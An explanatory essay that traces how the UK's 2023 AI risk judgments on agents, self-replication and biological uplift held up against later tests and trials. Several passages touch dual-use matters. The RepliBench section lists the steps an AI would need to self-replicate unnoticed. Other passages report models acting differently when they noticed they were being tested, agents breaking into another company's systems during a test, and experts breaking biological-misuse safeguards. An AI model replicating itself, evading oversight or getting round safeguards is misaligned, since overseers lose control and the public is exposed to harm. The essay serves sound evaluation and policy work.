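# How Government AI Risk Assessments Go Out of Date, and How Often They Need Updating

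## What government AI risk assessments are and how they go out of date

A government AI risk assessment is an official document that describes what advanced AI systems can do and what harm they could cause. The UK government published one, *Frontier AI*, in October 2023, a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In it, the government wrote that the AI agents of the time, systems that take a sequence of actions towards a goal with little human involvement, "often get stuck in loops".

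The remark no longer holds for the best agents. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the government's own testing body, the UK AI Security Institute, found that the leading models of late 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that take a human an hour or more. By mid-2025, the leading models succeeded over 40% of the time. In 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish, which an agent that keeps getting stuck in loops would not do.

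The 2023 sentence about loops is still on the UK government's website, under a line that reads "Updated 28 April 2025". According to the paper's change log, that update only added an annex, the government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), which was already fifteen months old. A reader who relies on the date at the top will think the sentence is eighteen months newer than it is.

### Who writes assessments and who relies on them

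Governments write some AI risk assessments themselves. The UK government published a three-part assessment in October 2023, according to its launch announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). The parts were a main discussion paper; *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the Government Office for Science wrote after consulting more than 50 experts; and *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which draws partly on intelligence assessments.

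Governments commission other assessments from independent scientists. After the Bletchley summit, the UK asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair an international report on the state of the science. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributing experts, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96. The team then began to issue Key Updates, short reports on selected topics between full editions. The *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers new capabilities, and the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026 and drew on over 100 experts.

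Governments nominate an advisory panel for these reports, but the writers decide the content. The panels for the interim and first full editions each included a member from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries. This is awkward because the report is meant to serve as common ground, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States.

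The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from all five UN regions. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva.

| Published | Document | Author | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *Frontier AI* discussion paper, with Annexes A and B | UK government | Discussion paper for a summit; not government policy |
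| May 2024 | International report, interim edition | Bengio (chair) | Independent synthesis of research; interim |
| January 2025 | First International AI Safety Report | Bengio (chair) | Independent synthesis; no policy recommendations |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | Bengio and colleagues | Short independent synthesis on capabilities and risks |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Bengio and colleagues | Short independent synthesis on safeguards |
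| December 2025 | Frontier AI Trends Report | UK AI Security Institute | Government test results; not a forecast |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues | Independent synthesis; no policy recommendations; narrower scope |
| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Independent scientific assessment; preliminary |

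None of these documents is binding, and several carry disclaimers that distinguish their content from the views of the governments that paid for them. People still rely on them. The British and French ministers who introduced the January 2025 report that Bengio chaired called it "a global reference point". "Reference baseline" has a similar meaning here. It is an assessment that others take as the agreed starting point for their own risk work.

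The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists government, industry and researchers as users of the institute's findings, and policy decisions and companies' choices about deploying models among the uses. Other countries also reuse published assessments. Australia's industry department republished the October 2025 Key Update, and the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) was still available to policymakers in June 2026, four months after the second full edition came out.

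Policymakers have a reason to keep relying on whatever assessment exists. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. An outdated assessment makes waiting look better than it is. A minister who reads in 2026 that AI agents get stuck in loops may conclude that there is no evidence for concern yet, when that evidence appeared a year earlier.

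### The basic terms

A **judgment** is a single checkable statement in an assessment, such as "AI agents fail at most tasks". Intelligence assessors tend to mark theirs. The UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, lists its "key judgements" under a heading of that name and ties each word of likelihood to a numerical range, so that "almost certainly" means 95 to 100%. Most other assessments leave their judgments unmarked in the prose, and neighbouring ones can go out of date at very different speeds. Shortly after the remark about loops, the UK government noted that many leading AI companies explicitly aim to build agents with general capabilities beyond those of humans, which is still true. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole document out of date, and each judgment has to be compared separately.

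The **evidence cut-off** is the date after which an assessment takes in no new evidence. For the first full international report, it was 5 December 2024, when the writing period ended. The report was published on 29 January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, so the production delay, the time from cut-off to publication, was 55 days.

The **lifetime of a judgment** runs from the evidence cut-off until the judgment no longer holds, so the production delay uses up part of it before publication. Suppose an assessor with a cut-off in late 2023 had written that AI models almost never complete hour-long software tasks. Figures from the UK AI Security Institute show that this was true at the cut-off and false by mid-2025, so the judgment's lifetime was at most about a year and a half. It may have been much shorter, because later tests can show that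 a judgment has expired but rarely show exactly when.

A **time horizon** is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The model itself may work much faster or slower. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading time horizon on a set of software and reasoning tasks had risen within a year from 18 minutes to over 2 hours, at a 50% success rate. Four months later, the second full edition reported that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. The later figure is lower because "reliably" is a stricter standard than a 50% success rate, not because agents had got worse. Without the success rates, readers comparing time horizons can't tell whether the models or the measure changed.

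**Uplift** is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they had before, such as web search. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. If, for illustration, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and 4.7 times those odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group succeeded. Without the internet group, researchers could measure how well people do with AI, but not how much of that is due to the AI.

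### Three ways a judgment goes out of date

**The world changes.** Developers release better models, so a statement that was true of earlier models can become false. The clearest evidence comes from testing different models on the same tasks. When the UK AI Security Institute did this with hour-long software tasks, success rose from under 5% to over 40%. Because the tasks were the same, the rise came from changes in the models.

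**An assessment can go out of date because people learn more about existing AI systems.** For example, a model may turn out to be more capable when it has better scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools and break a task into steps. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software engineering problems, the UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% over the strongest model with only a minimal scaffold. An assessor who had tested that model with the minimal scaffold would have reported too low a figure and would have had to correct it, even if no new model had appeared.

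Corrections can also lower estimates of what models can do. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the same benchmark, which found that models reproduced its problems with up to 35% verbatim overlap, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. The models had evidently memorised some of the problems in training, so their scores overstated their skill.

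The world often changes at the same time as the evidence improves. Researchers who studied AI and biological weapons after 2023 added comparison groups that earlier studies had lacked, but they also tested newer models, so working out how much each change affected the results takes care.

**An assessment can go out of date by omitting new developments, even if everything it says is still true.** In the weeks between the end of writing and the publication of the January 2025 report, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note at the front of the report advising readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote the risk assessments.

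Models like o3, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, soon became ordinary. Nine months later the report's leaders called them "background infrastructure" in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025).

Omitting a new threat is the hardest of these failures to detect, because a reviewer who checks an assessment sentence by sentence will find nothing to correct. The UK government prudently warned in Annex B that further threats "will almost certainly emerge that have not been anticipated", but it could not tell readers where to look for them.

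A change of scope can also leave older judgments without an update. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The January 2025 judgments are still the latest full treatment of those subjects in the series.

A judgment was wrong when written, rather than out of date, if it conflicted with the evidence available at the cut-off. For example, the UK government would have been wrong if it had written in October 2023 that no AI agent could find information by browsing the internet, because its own paper lists this among the things agents could already do. In the o3 case, by contrast, some of what the January 2025 report conveyed about the limits of AI was out of date on the day of publication, but the experts had described the evidence they had in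 early December.

More frequent updates help with judgments that have gone out of date, but they do much less for errors, which need better review before publication and prompt correction afterwards. Counting errors as outdated judgments also makes assessments seem to expire faster than they do, which leads people to ask for updates more often than the evidence warrants.

Some cases are borderline, mostly where later research shows that a judgment had been false all along. If nobody could have known this at the cut-off, the judgment belongs with those that better evidence has replaced. The remark about loops is not a borderline case, because it was right when the government wrote it. The UK government science office reported the same fault in AutoGPT, the best-known agent of 2023, based on research it did between April and September that year, and the institute's test results from late 2023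 fit the description.

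## The UK's 2023 judgments on AI agents, compared with later tests

In October 2023, the UK government wrote that AI agents "currently struggle to perform most tasks". They got stuck in loops, could not correct their own mistakes, or failed at crucial steps. In the same paper, the government judged that models were less reliable on long tasks, and that no AI system could keep itself running and copy itself across the internet without human help. The government's own testing body has since produced results relevant to each of these judgments, and some of the judgments have held up much better than others.

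### The evidence behind the judgments

The government's main example of an agent was AutoGPT, software that prompts the language model GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, assign them to other copies of itself, save important information to memory and browse the web. The sentence about agents struggling has no footnote, so a reader in 2023 could not tell which tasks the government meant, how long they were or how often agents failed at them.

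The government cited research on what agents could already do. One agent, Voyager, solved complex problems in the game Minecraft, and another did so in the survival game Crafter. Agents had also organised a party in a simulated town resembling *The Sims* and helped to synthesise chemicals by searching the web and writing code for laboratory robots. Much of this research used games and simulations, which gave little idea of how agents would perform in an office.

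The government based its judgment about long tasks on a test by ARC Evals, now called METR, which gave open-ended tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and failed to identify a company's recent hires. The government attributed the weakness partly to the limited amount of text a model could take in at once and partly to a shortage of training data from long tasks.

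The government cited the same study for its judgment on self-replication, noting that agents could perform some of the relevant tasks. Its judgments therefore relied heavily on a single study of four agents.

The government did not expect these limits to last. It wrote that advanced general-purpose agents "could be developed in the not too distant future", but noted that experts disagreed, especially about the timing. It also listed likely fixes, such as better scaffolds to help agents spot their own errors, a source of long-term memory, and more training data from long tasks. Anyone who read the whole paper could see that the judgment might soon be out of date, but the government did not specify a test result or date after which readers should stop relying on it.

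### The institute's tests of longer tasks

The UK AI Security Institute began testing models in November 2023, weeks after the paper came out, so its earliest results are a fair check on what the government had written. For its software tests, the institute grouped tasks by how long experts estimated they would take a human expert, and normally ran each model ten times on each task. Success on tasks of an hour or more rose from under 5% to over 40% by mid-2025.

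This is a large change, but it doesn't contradict the 2023 sentence as written, because an agent that succeeds a little over 40% of the time still fails at most of what it tries. However, many readers would have taken a sentence about getting stuck in loops to mean that agents are no use for an hour's work, and the result shows that this was wrong by mid-2025.

The institute found a similar rise in cyber security. In early 2023, the best models had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had an even chance on tasks that take an expert over an hour. Most models still couldn't complete longer sequences of actions. In one simulated computer network, an attacker has to find nine hidden pieces of text in sequence, and the institute reported results for the first three. Models increasingly found the easiest but rarely found the second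 or third. The two models that have since finished a multi-step attack simulation at the UK AI Security Institute are stronger evidence against the 2023 judgment on long tasks than the software scores are, because they had to complete every step.

### Tests of self-replication

The institute built RepliBench to test self-replication. Its 20 evaluations cover the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), get computing power, install itself there and keep its access. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that banks and other financial services run on new customers.

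The institute published a trend for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded over 60% of the time.

An AI system's chance of self-replicating is lower than its 60% score, because it would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The true figure is probably lower, because the best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real actions. The institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, so the government's 2023 judgment still held in December 2025.

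The tests measure what models can do when given the task, not whether they would try it unprompted. The institute had no evidence of spontaneous attempts. When the UK government announced the results, it said that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests.

This is only partly reassuring. The institute also searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. The results also cover only models released up to October 2025, well before July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into another company's systems.

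### How long a task agents can now complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the longest public record of agents' performance on software tasks. Its researchers proposed the time horizon as a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is:

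p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is 50%. The exponent b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), using METR's results, lists a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These figures give a b of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about two thirds of one-hour tasks and about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

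The table gives the horizons of some leading models at 50% success. The 2025 figures up to GPT-5 come from tdo, and the later ones come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| METR added the result | Model | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| 20 July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 6 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
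| 19 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| 20 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

By May 2026, the leading models had become too capable for METR's tests, and METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks that take humans far longer than the earlier ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a working week. A 40-hour week would be roughly 17 times GPT-5's horizon of fifteen months earlier, although the comparison is approximate because the tasks changed.

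The figures for long tasks are much less certain than those for short ones. After METR (2026) enlarged its earlier set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed humans on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Errors in the times recorded for humans could also shift all the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing the latest models' horizon of a working week by 2.3 gives about 17 hours, which is still far above the 2023 level.

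Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty for AI barely changed across tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Once agents can do 3-minute tasks, an assessment's judgment that they can't do 30-minute tasks is therefore unlikely to last.

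### How to date the failure of a judgment

A reviewer can use a record like METR's to estimate when a judgment stopped being true. The tests show only that the change happened between the last test that supports the judgment and the first that contradicts it, so the reviewer should report that interval rather than a single date.

The judgment that AI agents "struggle to perform most tasks" does not specify a kind of task, a length or a success rate, so a reviewer has to supply these before a test could contradict it. One possible version is that the best agents fail at more than half of software tasks that take a human expert two hours. This was true in late 2023, when agents almost never completed even tasks that take an expert one hour.

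The last leading model in METR's record that is consistent with the judgment is Grok 4, which METR added on 20 July 2025 with a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes. The first to contradict it is GPT-5, added 17 days later, on 6 August, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The judgment had by then lasted about 21 months from publication, and slightly longer from the evidence cut-off.

The horizons are too uncertain to support a figure as precise as seventeen days. If METR's figures were too low by a factor of 2.3, o3 would already have passed two hours in April 2025. If they were too high by the same factor, GPT-5's real horizon would have been about one hour, and the first model in the table to pass two hours would be Claude Opus 4.5, in December. The judgment therefore most likely failed in the summer of 2025, but it could have failed in spring or earlier, or as late as December.

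METR's dates also tend to make a judgment look as if it lasted longer than it did. They show when METR added a result, and testing a model usually takes it at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't test every model, so an untested one may have crossed the threshold first.

Both ends of the interval should come from the same set of tests. In April 2025, METR's result for o3 contradicted the judgment that agents fail at most hour-long software tasks, but in mid-2025 the institute's tests still supported it, with agents succeeding just over 40% of the time. A reviewer who mixed the two sets would conclude that the judgment had failed before the last test that supported it. Both results could be right, because the tasks differ and the institute's group includes tasks longer than an hour.

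The choice of success rate can matter more than the choice of tests. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, so by that standard a judgment that agents could not reliably complete hour-long tasks was still correct in August 2025. Governments could reduce guesswork for later reviewers by stating the task length and success rate in the judgment.

### Agents in ordinary work

One reasonable defence of the 2023 paper is that most work does not look like these tests. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Its test tasks also do not involve other people, although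 long projects tend to, as METR (2026) acknowledged in its notes on the limits of time horizons.

The latest models have not closed this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study. Two of the models were at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

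METR's November update supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by rewarding correct answers in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. This is harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to become clear.

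OpenAI's experience is probably the most useful evidence, because its staff use agents in their own jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) two months later, and Udinmwen (2026) gives the figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

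Some critics think estimated time horizons far exceed what AI companies measure in their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an estimated horizon for September 2026, 26.7 hours at 80% success, with OpenAI's and Google's measurements. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

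These ratios are less reliable than they look, partly because the 26.7 hours was reconstructed from a general index of AI capabilities rather than measured directly. Real workplaces also produce tasks that nobody could complete as described. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible at every length, no agent could reach 80%, however capable it was. METR makes a related point that if broken tasks limit every model to 98% success, every model's horizon at 99% is zero. Naam is right about the direction of the gap, which Epoch's and OpenAI's results support, but its size remains uncertain.

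The government's statement that agents "struggle to perform most tasks" is therefore still defensible if "most tasks" means the range of things people do at work. But its reason, that agents cannot correct themselves, is no longer true in general. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent that finishes such a task has to notice what went wrong and try something else. A policymaker who expects agents to fail because they go round in circles will underestimate the best of them, especially in software and cyber security.

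The judgment on long tasks also still holds, but only because it is so loosely worded. The government wrote that models were less reliable on tasks with many steps. This is true of GPT-5, which does far better on one-hour tasks than on eight-hour ones, but it would also be true of a model that could work for a month, as long as it did better on week-long tasks. The useful information is the task length at which agents start to fail. For well-specified software tasks, that length has gone from minutes to days.

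The government also noted in the 2023 paper that many real tasks need detailed knowledge of a particular company, project or body of code, which models lacked. This limitation explains much of what agents still get wrong. METR's tests mostly don't require this knowledge, so rising scores on them are weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

The 2023 judgment on self-replication also still holds because real conditions are harder than tests, but by a smaller margin than before. In 2023, the best models failed at almost all of the separate steps. By 2025, they could do most of the steps in simplified form. The remaining obstacles were installing themselves on new computers, keeping their access, and completing the whole sequence unnoticed.

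## The UK's 2023 judgment on help with biological weapons, compared with later studies

In October 2023, the UK government wrote that the impact of current AI systems on biological and chemical security risks was "still limited". It said it was unclear whether AI added anything beyond tools such as web search, because studies "do not yet control for this". Researchers have since made that comparison and found that AI gives beginners a lot of help with written work and much less, if any, with laboratory work. They still disagree about how much this adds to the risk of an attack.

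### What the government judged

The government cited studies in which AI models gave instructions for acquiring biological and chemical materials, and it said models had "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments". But it noted that significant barriers remained for new laboratory work. It thought that better models and laboratory automation could soon lower some of those barriers, and acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the risk.

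The word "limited" is hard to check because the government did not specify whether it meant help for a beginner or for a trained biologist, or how much help would be more than limited. The government also judged biological and chemical weapons together, but the later studies with comparison groups mostly deal with biology, so the chemical half has had much less scrutiny. The judgment covers only 2023 systems and is separate from the government's forecast about weapon instructions in Annex B.

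### Why the comparison with web search matters

Someone who wants to misuse biology already has search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and instructional videos, so a study without an internet-only group can greatly overstate what AI adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the biggest laboratory trial so far, found that 68.8% of beginners with access to AI learned to grow cells to a set standard, compared with 55.3% of those who had only the internet. AI could therefore account for about 13 percentage points of the success, and even that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Without the internet-only group, the result would have suggested that AI can make a beginner competent within weeks.

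An internet-only group is also harder to arrange than it was in 2023, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, and 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to study. The UK government asked for a comparison with web search without AI, which fewer and fewer people use. That is still the right comparison for measuring what AI adds in total, but it no longer describes what an ordinary person with a search engine can do.

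### Studies of written and digital work

The first good evidence came in January 2024, three months after the UK government's paper, when OpenAI published a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

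This is the fairest check on the 2023 judgment, because GPT-4 was one of the leading models when the government wrote it. When researchers tested the same model with the comparison group added, they found little uplift. The government's "still limited" was therefore a reasonable description of the systems available at the time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly reports that early controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could do with the internet.

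Later studies used newer models and found that AI helped much more. In the protocol-writing study that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, the odds of success were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for those with only the internet. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 2.8, is a large effect that would raise a 20% success rate to about 41%.

A 2026 study described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* covered eight sets of biosecurity tasks that people can do on a computer. Beginners with AI got just over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The headline figure of 4.16 is the ratio of the two groups' odds of answering correctly, and it doesn't show that beginners with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

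Both of these studies had the control group that the government wanted, but so did OpenAI's in January 2024, so adding a control group can't explain the larger effects. Better models are the most likely explanation, although the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

### Comparisons with experts

The UK AI Security Institute also compares models with people who have PhDs or equivalent experience. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. The questions are difficult, and the experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

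A model first beat the biology experts at the start of 2024. By late 2025, the best models scored about 61% of the available marks, up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, a model first beat the experts in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, every leading model the institute tested beat them, and the best scored almost 90% higher. Models did not beat the experts at advising from photographs of laboratory work until mid-2025.

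The government's phrase "some ability to design and troubleshoot" had therefore become a serious understatement within about nine months. It was still true, because a model that beats every expert also has some ability, but it would have misled a reader in 2025.

Scores like these used to help rule out risk, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to turn a beginner into one. A co-author of the laboratory trial pointed out in a post for METR (2026) that this reasoning no longer works. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But high scores don't show that the risk is real, since they measure what the model knows and not what a person can do with it. To measure that, researchers have to watch people work with the models.

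### The laboratory trial of 2025

Before 2025, the few public studies of AI in a working laboratory either had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

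The participants worked alone for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Three of their five tasks formed a core sequence that models how someone would produce a virus from its genetic code. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the extra filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

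Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. They calculated that, at the much lower rates they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial using the same kind of one-sided test would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

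The trial is still informative about very large effects. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, AI multiplied people's odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7. If it had improved their odds of completing the laboratory work by as much, from a starting rate of 6.6%, about 25% of the AI group, or 19 people, would have finished, but only four did.

The AI group did somewhat better on less demanding measures. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and they met the cell-growing standard about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

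| Study | Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Written answers on biological threats | Baseline | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Writing a laboratory protocol | Baseline | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| 2026 study cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* | Eight sets of digital tasks | About 5% accuracy | Just over 17% accuracy |
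| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Completing the core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

No research group appears to have published a second laboratory trial on this scale. The trial's models were already old when the results came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. According to METR, four new leading models came out while the trial was still running. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year, independently of model releases, to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly.

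### Why success on paper and at the bench differ

Someone following a written protocol has to notice when something looks wrong. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a technique is easier to copy after seeing it than after reading about it.

Beginners may also not know when an AI's answer is wrong or what to ask next. Experts write most biology tests for AI, in technical language, and can often recognize a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group came to see AI as less useful between the second and eighth weeks, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

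Some participants may not have used the models well. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more practice with the models might not have changed the result. In the UK AI Security Institute's own laboratory studies, which it had yet to publish in full, beginners who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at difficult tasks. Neither finding settles whether more practice helps, because people choose how much to use AI, and those who use it most may be the keenest or the most stuck.

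The models also made mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to make a choice on a computer before starting the practical work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, so a lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

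Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 requested several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, which is about twice the success rate in the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, in which case 41% is too high for beginners in general. Even so, the finding weakens the argument that the need for hands-on skill will protect against misuse however the models change.

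This affects how long the trial's result will hold. Better models would help only slowly if beginners failed because they lacked practice, but could remove the problem at once if the AI misled them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found in older models, and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is plausible, but it predicts how people will perform in a laboratory from the quality of written advice, and the 2025 trial showed that such predictions can be very wrong.

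### The developers' precautions in 2025

Before the trial was over, AI companies had to decide how to release their models. Bengio and colleagues noted in the 2026 edition of the international report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July.

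Both companies made these decisions as a precaution, because their test results were no longer reassuring. Neither had shown that its model gave beginners dangerous help. The decisions are therefore good evidence that the old tests no longer worked, but much weaker evidence of uplift. Claude Opus 4, without the extra filters, was one of the models available in the 2025 trial, and the AI group still did no better at completing the core sequence.

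The trial doesn't show that the precautions were unnecessary, because it was too small to detect a moderate effect and tested only beginners. It also took far longer than the usual gap between the end of a model's training and its planned release, which METR describes as days or a few weeks. The post recommends building safeguards before a trial finds they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop.

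The safeguards have become harder to get around. The UK AI Security Institute tested two systems released six months apart, looking for a method that would reliably extract answers to biological misuse requests. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known technique, while breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new technique. But the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and some other recent systems had much weaker protection.

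Safeguards complicate any judgment about impact. A model may become more capable while its public version becomes harder to misuse, so the risk from that version could stay the same or even fall. This does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove their trained refusals, and the developer can't correct a weakness in downloaded copies. A single judgment about "current systems" covers both kinds of model, although the difference between them was large by 2025.

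### The US Homeland Security report

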